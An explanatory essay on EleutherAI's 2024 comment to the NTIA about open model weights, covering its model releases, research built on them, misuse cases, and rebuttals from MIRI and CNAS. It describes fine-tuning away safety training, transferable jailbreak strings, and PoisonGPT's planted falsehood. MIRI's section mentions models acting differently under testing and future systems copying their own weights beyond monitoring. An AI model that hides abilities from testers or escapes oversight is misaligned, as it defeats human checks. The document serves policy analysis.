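# EleutherAI's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open model weights, and how the government's report answered it

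## Open model weights and the 2024 government consultation

In March 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, sent a written comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce. The NTIA had asked the public what the government should do, if anything, about powerful AI models that anyone can download and run. EleutherAI argued against restrictions, and it had a stake in the answer because it had been giving away its own language models since 2021. The dispute was about what happens when a developer puts the file containing a model's weights on the internet.

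### What weights are

An AI model takes an input, such as a user's question, and computes an output from it. The numbers inside the model that determine this output are called weights, or parameters, and a model "with 20 billion parameters" has 20 billion of them. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. It passes a huge number of examples through the model (for a large language model, trillions of fragments of text called tokens) and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to what the developer wants.

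Training is expensive, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2024 that the cost for leading models doubles about every ten months. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, repeats that figure. Someone who has the finished weights can skip the expense, as NTIA (2024) pointed out in the press release that opened the consultation.

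Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and don't release them. Such a model is called closed. Customers send text to it and receive its replies through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

### What changes when a developer publishes them

Other people can alter a model once its weights are open. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data hardly covered. They can also alter it without new data by storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging several models into one. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

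Removing safeguards takes just as few resources. Anyone who has the weights of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered copy. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or through the fine-tuning that some companies offer over an API. But the company still controls access to the model, so it can screen what customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. NTIA judged that these defences do not work reliably once the weights are public. The difference between open and closed models here is therefore one of degree, and much of the later argument was about how large it is.

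Publication is also irreversible in practice. A developer can take the file down from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, but people who already have it can go on copying it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Although the developer can't regain control, others can sometimes limit a model's use or spread. Very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal takedown requests. GitHub, which hosts software projects, told the NTIA that most files on the public internet stay obscure unless a platform helps them spread, so platforms have some influence over a model's reach.

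When a model's weights are open, anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented, can run it without sending data to its developer. A hospital or a bank may need this confidentiality, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse. No technical arrangement neatly separates the two, because confidentiality here means that the developer cannot see how the model is used.

The last change matters most to researchers. Outsiders studying a closed model can generally see only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, they can also examine what happens in between, which is known as interpretability research. NTIA counted this access as a safety benefit because it lets universities, non-profits and individuals without a large model look for vulnerabilities and test defences. It added that such experiments can also reveal new ways to attack closed models, which share properties with open ones.

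### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish a model's weights, training data, code and documentation separately. The weights also exist in several versions: the final weights from the main training run, the weights of later fine-tuned variants, and checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The final weights are enough to run and modify a model, but they do not show what text it learned from, and they give little help in working out when during training it gained an ability. Researchers need the data and the checkpoints for that, which is why EleutherAI published both the checkpoints and the data order for Pythia, its 2023 family of models.

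Access can also vary by person and over time. A developer may give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that problems have time to surface. Licences may forbid certain uses but are hard to enforce. A company may publish a base model and keep the product built on it closed. Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, all told the NTIA that openness is a spectrum or gradient.

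The government, however, asked about one point on that spectrum, the wide availability of weights. A rule based on that availability would treat a company that publishes only a finished model the same as a research group that also publishes its data, code and checkpoints.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI belongs to the second kind. By its own account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from that year whose weights OpenAI did not release. An early version of its website called it a "grassroots collection of researchers". By early 2023 many core members had left for jobs or to start companies, and most of those who remained could not keep up their research alongside a forty-hour working week. EleutherAI then announced that it was forming a non-profit institute under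 Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, funded by donations and grants. The funders included Stability AI and Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*; both companies have a commercial interest in open models. The announcement also explained that the group had trained large models because researchers like its members needed hands-on access to them, and that it could now turn to the research it had wanted them for. Its stated purpose is still similar. EleutherAI describes the technology as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", and holds that the employees of a handful of profit-making companies should not be the only ones to decide its future. It aims to advance research on interpretability and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), to keep the study of large models from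 being confined to a few firms, and to educate people about the technology's capabilities and risks.

### The executive order

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, on open weights, states that publishing them can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research, including safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing these risks and benefits.

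Section 4.6 applies only to what the order calls dual-use foundation models. A model of this kind learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns from the data itself without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives examples:

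- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

The definition's wording on easy modification strongly affects open models, because fine-tuning is an easy modification. A model meets the definition even if the developer ships it with technical measures against the dangerous use.

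The size threshold of 10 billion parameters is cruder. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open models fall below it, since better training methods let small new models match large old ones. The models that people use to make child sexual abuse images are also far smaller. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model with 20 billion parameters, is above the threshold, though size alone does not make a model dual-use.

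Another section of the order told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report on their training runs, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order asked only for advice on publishing weights, and it gave that task to NTIA, which describes itself as the body that "advises the President on telecommunications and information policy issues". NTIA could recommend that the government restrict open weights, but section 4.6 gave it no power to impose a restriction itself.

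### The request for comment

A request for comment is a formal notice in which a US agency asks the public questions before it acts or reports. The NTIA announced this one on 21 February 2024, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February. The agency began by saying that open models could help small businesses and universities, let outside experts scrutinise AI systems, and strengthen competition. It said they could also help people make intimate images of others without consent or run disinformation campaigns, and that the computing power needed to fine-tune them kept shrinking.

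The NTIA named EleutherAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI as developers whose public models had fostered a more open field. In a footnote on security, the agency also cited an experiment by Andy Zou and colleagues, who had found strings of text that made chatbots produce objectionable content. The strings worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems as well as on open models, including EleutherAI's Pythia.

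Nine numbered questions followed, most with several parts. The NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and whether wide availability should be defined by a set number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. It also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In questions 2 and 3, the central ones, it asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of private weights, and what benefits public weights bring that fully closed models do not. One part of question 2 extended the comparison to other software and sources of information.

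Participants in the debate call this the marginal risk or marginal benefit of open weights, meaning what publication adds to what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already make possible. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. An open model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if people can find an equally good explanation with a search engine, but it adds more if the only other source is a closed model that refuses to answer. NTIA later adopted marginal risk as the measure for its report and noted that commenters generally agreed with it.

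Other questions bore directly on EleutherAI's practice. The NTIA asked several times whether releasing training data or source code with the weights changes the risks and benefits. It asked which parts of a model an outsider needs in order to evaluate it, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, and at what cost. It also asked what lessons to draw from the history of open-source software, how licences affect competition, and whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fail safety standards. Commenters would disagree most clearly on question 7, which concerned the US government's proper role in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". In question 8, on making rules that last, the NTIA asked whether a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would remain useful in the long term.

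Comments were due by 27 March, thirty days after publication. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and other associations had already asked for an extension, and the Chamber's comment repeated its concerns about the "short comment period" (Richards, 2024). NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, all publicly available on Regulations.gov. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes EleutherAI's comment as warning that restrictions would have considerable drawbacks and comparatively little benefit.

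The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. Four days later NTIA (2024) published its recommendations, which favoured monitoring open models over restricting them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had called for the consultation.

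## What EleutherAI released and what others did with it

By the time the NTIA opened its consultation in February 2024, EleutherAI had published a large training dataset and four sets of language models, and its standing in the debate came from these releases.

| Release | Published | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (dataset) | end of 2020 | 825 GiB of text | varies by source |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | up to 2.7 billion parameters | MIT |
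| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Pythia | 2023 | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including for profit, and they rule out no particular use.

### The Pile

Reproducing GPT-3 required text as well as computers, and OpenAI had kept its training data private, so EleutherAI assembled its own collection of 22 datasets. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) documents the collection source by source. Filtered web pages make up 18% of the training mix, biomedical articles 14% and a collection of books called Books3 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

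For each dataset, the group also documented whether the text was public, whether its collection complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the writers had consented to such use, counting unclear consent as refusal. Five of the 22 datasets failed both the terms-of-service and consent tests. Books3 came from a private file-sharing site, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the books' owners had not authorised their posting. They argued that US law allowed the use because it was non-commercial and transformative. They also accepted that the Pile might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but argued that halting the technology was nearly impossible and that making it safe would require experiments.

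When EleutherAI published its training data, it redistributed the work of people who had not agreed to this, a problem that publishing only the weights would have avoided. EleutherAI's more recent corpus, the Common Pile, uses openly licensed text.

### The first models, and the reasons for releasing them

GPT-Neo appeared in March 2021, as InfoQ (2021) reported, and GPT-J followed on 9 June, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. Connor Leahy set out the case for publishing such models that year in a post for EleutherAI, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

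Leahy's main reason was safety research, some of which requires access to the model itself. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size looked safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

Leahy also argued that withholding the weights would achieve little. He estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that simply making a known design bigger worked. Well-funded groups could then build their own models, and he expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm. On disinformation, he called language models a "Photoshop for text" and thought society needed to study the attacks and develop defences.

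The 99% is a judgement, not a calculated figure. As evidence that almost anyone could build such a model, Leahy pointed to EleutherAI itself, a group of volunteers using donated computing power. But the group had not yet built a model of GPT-3's size, and a year later its largest had about a ninth as many parameters. EleutherAI would not, however, release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

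That largest model was GPT-NeoX-20B, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained on 96 graphics processors, releasing a checkpoint for every thousand training steps. It beat FairSeq 13B, another public model, on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. Running GPT-NeoX-20B took two high-end consumer graphics cards, and fine-tuning it took far more, so the group conceded that wide access would require computing power as well as weights.

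Black and colleagues also answered the objection that the release would speed up the AI race. They wrote that the most aggressive companies already had better models, so the release would mainly benefit people with less money and equipment. They also argued that companies and governments able to train their own models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They added that the argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and told other developers to make their own assessment.

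Stella Biderman later told the US Senate that three of the group's models had each been "the largest open source language model in the world" when released. That is true only among working English-language models with GPT-3's basic design, known as decoder-only. Google's T5, which has a different design and 11 billion parameters, was larger than GPT-Neo and GPT-J and was public before either. Black and colleagues also list PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, as public.

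### How Pythia works

By 2023 other developers had released larger models, and EleutherAI shifted its focus from providing access to models to studying how they learn. Comparing two finished models reveals little about how they learn if they were trained on different text in a different order.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) removed these differences in *Pythia*. They trained 16 models, eight of different sizes on the Pile and eight of the same sizes on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The eight models in each set trained on the same text in the same order and with the same batch size, so any given training step used the same text for all eight.

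EleutherAI saved each model 154 times: once before training, ten times during the first 512 steps, and then every thousand steps until training ended at step 143,000. It also published a tool that reconstructs the exact data used at each training step.

If a finished Pythia model can answer a certain kind of question, a researcher can test its checkpoints in sequence until the ability appears, then inspect the roughly two billion tokens the model was trained on since the previous checkpoint. Repeating the test on Pythia models of other sizes shows whether the timing depends on size. To test a suspected cause, the researcher can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training data and resume training.

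### Studies that needed the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores a fact. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in, and scrambled its internal representation of the name so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from states just before the answer, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

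To check this, they altered the weights of one such layer so that the model would state a falsehood. They tested this on GPT-J across 2,000 false facts. The edited model preferred the new claim 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they reworded the prompt. The edits were not supposed to change answers about similar subjects, and the model still preferred the truth about those in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the false facts just as well, but the model then preferred the truth about similar subjects in only 10.3% of cases.

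The work required the weights but not the Pile, since the team took the statistics it needed from Wikipedia text. The discovery also did not depend on EleutherAI, because the main tracing experiments used GPT-2 XL, a smaller model that OpenAI had released. The team used GPT-J to show that the editing worked on a larger model.

A follow-up paper relied more on EleutherAI's work, because both models it tested were EleutherAI's. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, and the model then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. They also edited thousands of facts in GPT-NeoX-20B. Making edits one after another works less well. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive edits to GPT-J increasingly disturbed other facts.

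Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took on a different obstacle to interpretability. A single unit inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The team recorded the internal activity of two small Pythia models as lists of numbers and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list x from a few entries in a learned dictionary. The training minimises

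‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction and c holds the amount of each dictionary entry used. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many entries at once.

Some entries had a clear meaning. One responded to apostrophes, and deleting that entry mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows. The dictionary clearly beat the alternatives in early layers, but barely in the last one, on an automated test of how well a short description predicts an entry's activity. Cunningham and colleagues needed the weights because ordinary APIs do not expose internal activity. They used text from the Pile for convenience and did not need the checkpoints. All three lead authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, so this is partly the group's use of its own release. Researchers still debate the method's value, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability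 in NLP* (2026) is a critical survey of it.

### A study that needed the training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which can expose private information. Earlier researchers had identified only 600 such passages in GPT-2, partly because they could not search its training data.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the Pile GPT-Neo and GPT-J had memorised. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced those 50 exactly. Because some endings are easy to guess, they ran the same test on GPT-2 models, which had been trained on other text, for comparison. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-2 completed about 6% and a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. A tenfold increase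 in model size raised the share completed by 19 percentage points. They estimated from a plain random sample that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

The experiment used only the models' outputs, so a suitable API might have replaced the weights. But nothing could replace the training data, as the team found with OPT, a family of models from Meta. The OPT weights were public, but the researchers did not have the training data, which was a modified version of the Pile. Even an OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which had 125 million. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether Meta's careful preparation of the data had reduced memorisation or whether OPT had memorised other text instead.

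### Studies that needed the checkpoints

Pythia's creators used it for three experiments that they said no earlier set of models allowed. In one, they repeated the last 7% of training for four models, using the same text but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. All four then relied less on gender stereotypes in a test of matching pronouns to occupations, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to favour the opposite of the stereotype. Language performance hardly suffered. Because nothing else differed, the pronouns must have caused the change.

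In another experiment, they found that memorised passages were spread evenly through training, though they had expected models to memorise more of the text from late in training. Developers therefore cannot prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end. The experiment required the finished weights and the order of the training data. In the remaining experiment, they counted how often the terms in a question had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a link between that frequency and correct answers emerged after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly lacked this link.

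*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a small or partly trained model could be used to predict what the full one would memorise, so that a developer could stop training in time. The results were mostly negative. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised only 55% of the passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. An early checkpoint of the large model had memorised 50% of them, and the figure passed 90% only when training was about 86% complete, too late to save much money.

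Researchers have kept building on Pythia. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues retrained Pythia models of five small sizes, nine times each with different random starting conditions, to find out how much the results of a single run depend on chance. Training mostly followed the same course, though a few runs were outliers. The study needed Pythia's data and training code, and it released about 7,000 new checkpoints.

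### Misuse

The best-known cases of misuse all involve GPT-J. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, presented GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and extremism. Bots that Kilcher ran with the model had posted tens of thousands of messages on the board, to people who had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model, and several hundred researchers signed a letter condemning the experiment. What happened and which model was involved are clear because Kilcher explained the experiment publicly and shared the weights, but its effect on readers of a board already full of such posts is much harder to establish.

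PoisonGPT was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In July 2023 the company edited GPT-J to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon while otherwise behaving almost normally, then uploaded the copy to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The edit relied on research by Meng and colleagues, who had warned that people could use such editing to plant misinformation. Mithril documented the work itself and had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product to certify where a model comes from. The case shows that someone could deceive users this way, but it is not evidence that a criminal had done so.

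WormGPT came from actual criminals, and the evidence about it is the weakest. Also in July 2023, the email security company SlashNext reported that a seller on a cybercrime forum was offering WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards built on GPT-J. SlashNext tried it and received a persuasive fraudulent email asking for payment of an invoice. Many news outlets repeated the story, but readers could not check which model the chatbot ran on because the seller offered access to the tool but not its weights. The reports also did not establish how much fraud it enabled.

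These users were individuals and a small company with little money, the kind of user Black and colleagues expected to benefit most from open weights. None of them resembled the well-funded actors Leahy's argument focused on. The known damage was small, which fits EleutherAI's view that users with little money do less harm. But competent criminals and governments have strong reasons to hide what they use, so a list of public cases probably leaves out the most serious ones.

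### The missing comparison

EleutherAI now reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 research papers of its own. These figures show that people used the models, although a download may be a server fetching the same file again. They do not show what would have happened if the group had kept its weights private.

Some of the research would probably have gone ahead without EleutherAI's releases. Meng and colleagues made their central finding on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues also found more memorisation in the larger models of Google's T5 family, whose weights and training data were both public, though the effect of repeated text was less clear there. Pythia would have been harder to replace, because in 2023 Biderman and colleagues found no other public set of models that met their requirements. It stood out because its data order and checkpoints were available as well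 as its weights.

The same reasoning applies to the misuse. Kilcher could have fine-tuned FairSeq or OPT in 2022, and by mid-2023 a criminal could choose among many stronger open models. Later cases depended less on EleutherAI's decision to publish in 2021, unless that decision had encouraged other developers to publish their models.

Meta's OPT models are a small example of partly restricted release. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta gave the largest, with 175 billion, only to researchers who applied. Carlini's team at Google Research could not get access to the largest model, so their measurements stopped at 66 billion. The restriction prevented that measurement, but nobody can say how much misuse it prevented.

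## What EleutherAI told the NTIA, and who disagreed

EleutherAI's comment ran to at least 24 pages, and two published accounts convey its argument. One is a one-paragraph summary by the Open Source Initiative, which was then drafting a definition of open-source AI and had signed a joint letter to NTIA on the benefits of openness. The thesis and most of the reasons below come from that summary. The other is a set of four endnotes in which NTIA quotes or cites the comment, including some of its wording on safety research and on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

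### The case against restrictions

EleutherAI argued that restricting open-weight models would sacrifice a lot and achieve comparatively little. According to the comment's summary, most of the losses would fall on people who deploy the models. With an open model, they can decide what it is able to do and what their users may do with it, study its internal behaviour while it is in service, and check the training process, especially the training data, for signs that the model is unsafe for their purpose. Open models are also cheaper to run and suit work with private information in medicine, government benefits and personal finance.

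The comment argued that open weights let people outside a few industry labs work on making models safer, which broadens the methods tried and the range of people who audit models. Its example was a memorisation study by Carlini and colleagues at Google, who acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper that the research "would not have been possible without EleutherAI's complete public release" of the Pile and the GPT-Neo models.

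This is good evidence, since it comes from researchers at a company with large models of its own. But it supports publishing training data more strongly than publishing weights. The word "complete" is important because the experiment needed both the models' outputs and the text they were trained on. A rule against publishing weights would still have let EleutherAI publish that text, the Pile.

All these reasons concern the harm a restriction would do. The summary contains no argument for the other half of the thesis, that a restriction would bring little benefit. Leahy had offered one in 2021, when he wrote that well-funded groups could build their own models anyway, but neither account attributes it to the 2024 comment. One passage that NTIA quotes even counts against this half of the thesis. In it, EleutherAI named money as the main constraint on open models and warned that a few wealthy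 backers could withdraw it at any time. If so few backers pay for the strongest open models, a rule that binds them could have a large effect on which models the public gets.

### Which benefits need more than weights

Some of the benefits need little besides the weights, which were what the government had asked about. Privacy is the clearest case, since users only have to run the model locally. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) agreed, although it was much more worried about open weights than EleutherAI was. In the CNAS comment, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers also wrote that customers who host a model themselves are protected if a provider has an outage or retires the model.

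Control over a model's abilities also requires hardware. Withers pointed out that consumer equipment cannot practically run or fine-tune the largest models. The Alliance for Trust in AI opposed restrictions but doubted that weights alone give users enough information to change much about what they can build.

The claim about cost was already open to challenge in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun to sell cheaper and faster versions of their best models, and Withers judged these generally the best available across a wide range of prices. The claim is stronger for small models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the NTIA that Mistral 7B could run on a laptop or even a phone.

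Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal behaviour, but having the weights does not mean that anyone can understand them. The work on Pythia described earlier found a component that responds to apostrophes, which is not nearly enough for a hospital to judge whether a model is safe for its patients.

Researchers cannot inspect a model's training data with the weights alone, as Carlini and colleagues found with Meta's OPT. Withers wrote that users without documentation of the data remain at a disadvantage to the developer, and Hugging Face told the NTIA that poor documentation makes it harder to find a model's flaws and biases. This part of EleutherAI's case applies to models released the way EleutherAI releases them, and gives little support to a company that publishes only the finished model.

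### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, works on the risks of AI systems that surpass human abilities. It sent its comment on 27 March 2024, the day of the deadline. MIRI (2024) accepted that the systems of the time were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It wanted to set a precedent for later systems, under which developers would publish weights only when they could be confident that no significant harm would follow.

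The argument starts from the premise that nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called such predictions a "fun guessing game". Testing a finished model can also miss abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it, such as better prompts, further fine-tuning, or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps). A developer could therefore publish a model that had passed every test, and someone could discover a dangerous ability in it a year later. The developer of a closed model could then restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can recall published weights.

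Irreversibility matters here only because it is uncertain whether a published model will stay harmless. If a model were certain to stay harmless, nobody would object that its release couldn't be undone.

MIRI also distrusted the available tests because they may not draw out a model's full ability, so a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model can't conclude that it is unable to give any. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and MIRI cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even a correct finding that a model lacks some ability may not last, because others can add the ability by fine-tuning the model for a fraction of the original training cost.

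Removing safeguards costs even less. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging its performance. OpenAI's comment gave an example of what developers lose by giving up control of their models. The company had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

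MIRI wanted confidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities before its release, but it also held that no current method can rule them out. Taken literally, these positions would prevent every release, including those MIRI supported. It called outside research an important reason for making current models more open. In practice, it was relying on a rough judgement that the models of 2024 were weak. It proposed keeping later models closed if they could give meaningful help with serious harm, but it said testers could not yet establish that a model lacked this ability.

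### Whether controlled access could replace open weights

MIRI proposed that the government preserve the research benefit by funding ways for researchers to study the internals of powerful models without receiving a copy of the weights. One option it suggested was the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives academics computing power. RAND, a policy research organisation, also told the NTIA that controlled access could provide many of the benefits with less risk.

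MIRI and EleutherAI disagree here about models that already exist. Biderman, in the separate statement to the Senate, said that companies "regularly suspend accounts" of researchers who test the limits of their models, and objected to systems that only the developer and its approved auditors can examine. A company that grants access can withdraw it, and has a reason to when the findings are embarrassing. A public programme with a guaranteed right of access would meet this objection, but a voluntary arrangement would not.

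Expense is another obstacle. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, noted that many academic developers of biological models lack the time, money and infrastructure to run an API. EleutherAI was in a similar position in 2021, when it was a group of volunteers using donated computers. Serving thousands of outside researchers from its own machines would have cost much more than uploading a file.

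### The comparison with open-source software

People who defend open weights often cite the record of open-source software, and the NTIA had asked what could be learned from it. Withers thought the comparison was only partly sound. Publishing a program's code lets more people find and fix flaws that an attacker could use to harm its users. But a powerful AI model can be dangerous without any flaw, because the person operating it may intend harm, and having more people examine the model doesn't prevent that.

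Models are also harder to repair than conventional software. Programmers can read source code because other people wrote it, but they can't read a model's weights that way, and engineers usually can't isolate a "bug" in the weights and fix it. Withers did not consider the matter settled, however, and wanted claims on both sides tested. Direct access to the weights does appear to help researchers find particularly strong attacks, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a model.

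The submission also raised a danger that a developer's own tests cannot detect. In early 2024 no model was capable of sophisticated hacking, partly because the most relevant training material, such as working attack code, is scarce in public. But a government may hold a private collection of it. Once a downloadable model comes close to being useful for such hacking, a state could fine-tune it on that collection and make it more dangerous than the version the developer tested.

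CNAS was mainly concerned with national security. US export controls limit China's supply of the chips that large training runs need, but a Chinese lab can get around that limit by downloading an American model. Withers noted that leading Chinese labs had already copied the design and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality. But reliance on American models might slow China's own innovation. On this view, one attractive policy would be to encourage the release of American models about level with China's or slightly ahead, and discourage the release of the most advanced ones. The threshold would rise as Chinese models improved, and most of what EleutherAI had released would fall well below it.

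### How far behind open models were

How much a restriction could achieve depends partly on how long an open model takes to match a closed one. EleutherAI wrote that this time is "difficult to predict reliably", but others gave widely differing figures. MIRI estimated about two years, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year, and Stability AI gave a figure of about eight months for one recent pair of models.

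MIRI and Stability AI both measured from GPT-3.5. MIRI dated that model to March 2022 and counted to Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, a gap of 21 months. Stability AI counted to Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so its eight months must begin in late 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. Much of the difference therefore comes from when each dated GPT-3.5 and which open model each counted as a match.

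Withers expected the lag to grow, for several reasons:

- The cost of training a leading model would pass $1 billion within a few years if spending kept rising at the same rate, and a company that gives its weights away has fewer ways to earn that back.
- Leading labs had stopped publishing their designs and training methods.
- Good public text was running short, so the best models would depend more on private or artificially generated data.

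Mistral was already an example. It had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only through online services.

A long lag between closed models and open ones weakens MIRI's argument from uncertainty. If a closed model of equal ability has been in use for two years by the time an open one appears, its developer and the government have had time to learn what such models can do. That evidence is incomplete, because the closed model ran with its safeguards on and hostile users could not fine-tune it freely. There would be no such early evidence if an open developer reached the front of the field, and Meta was spending heavily to get there.

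The speed of progress also affects any rule based on training effort. MIRI reported that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If a model needs C₀ operations today, an equally capable one will need

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/8)

after t months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes an eighth as many after two years, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower the threshold quickly, using forecasts instead of waiting for each new model.

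### Which models each side was discussing

Some of the dispute disappears when existing models are considered separately from future ones. EleutherAI's evidence came from models like GPT-Neo, which almost nobody in the consultation thought could cause a catastrophe. MIRI's main warnings were about systems that did not yet exist, including ones that could copy their own weights to somewhere nobody could monitor them. A reader could accept that releasing GPT-J did more good than harm and still oppose releasing a much more capable successor. EleutherAI itself had made a similar distinction in 2021, when it ruled out publishing a model of unprecedented size.

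They did disagree on one point about current systems. MIRI wrote that these systems might already be more useful to malicious people than a search engine, because they can combine information and tailor an explanation to the person asking. Experiments can test this claim about marginal risk.

The remaining disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. GitHub told the NTIA that the available evidence did not justify restrictions, and the software and business groups in the Open Source Initiative's list mostly agreed. MIRI held that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected, but the clearest evidence of harm from open weights would come from a model that has already been released and cannot be recalled. A government that insists on that evidence therefore accepts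 at least one harmful release. Withers added that the effect of any one release fades as more capable models appear, but this does little to reduce the risk if those models are also open.

### Training without the dangerous text

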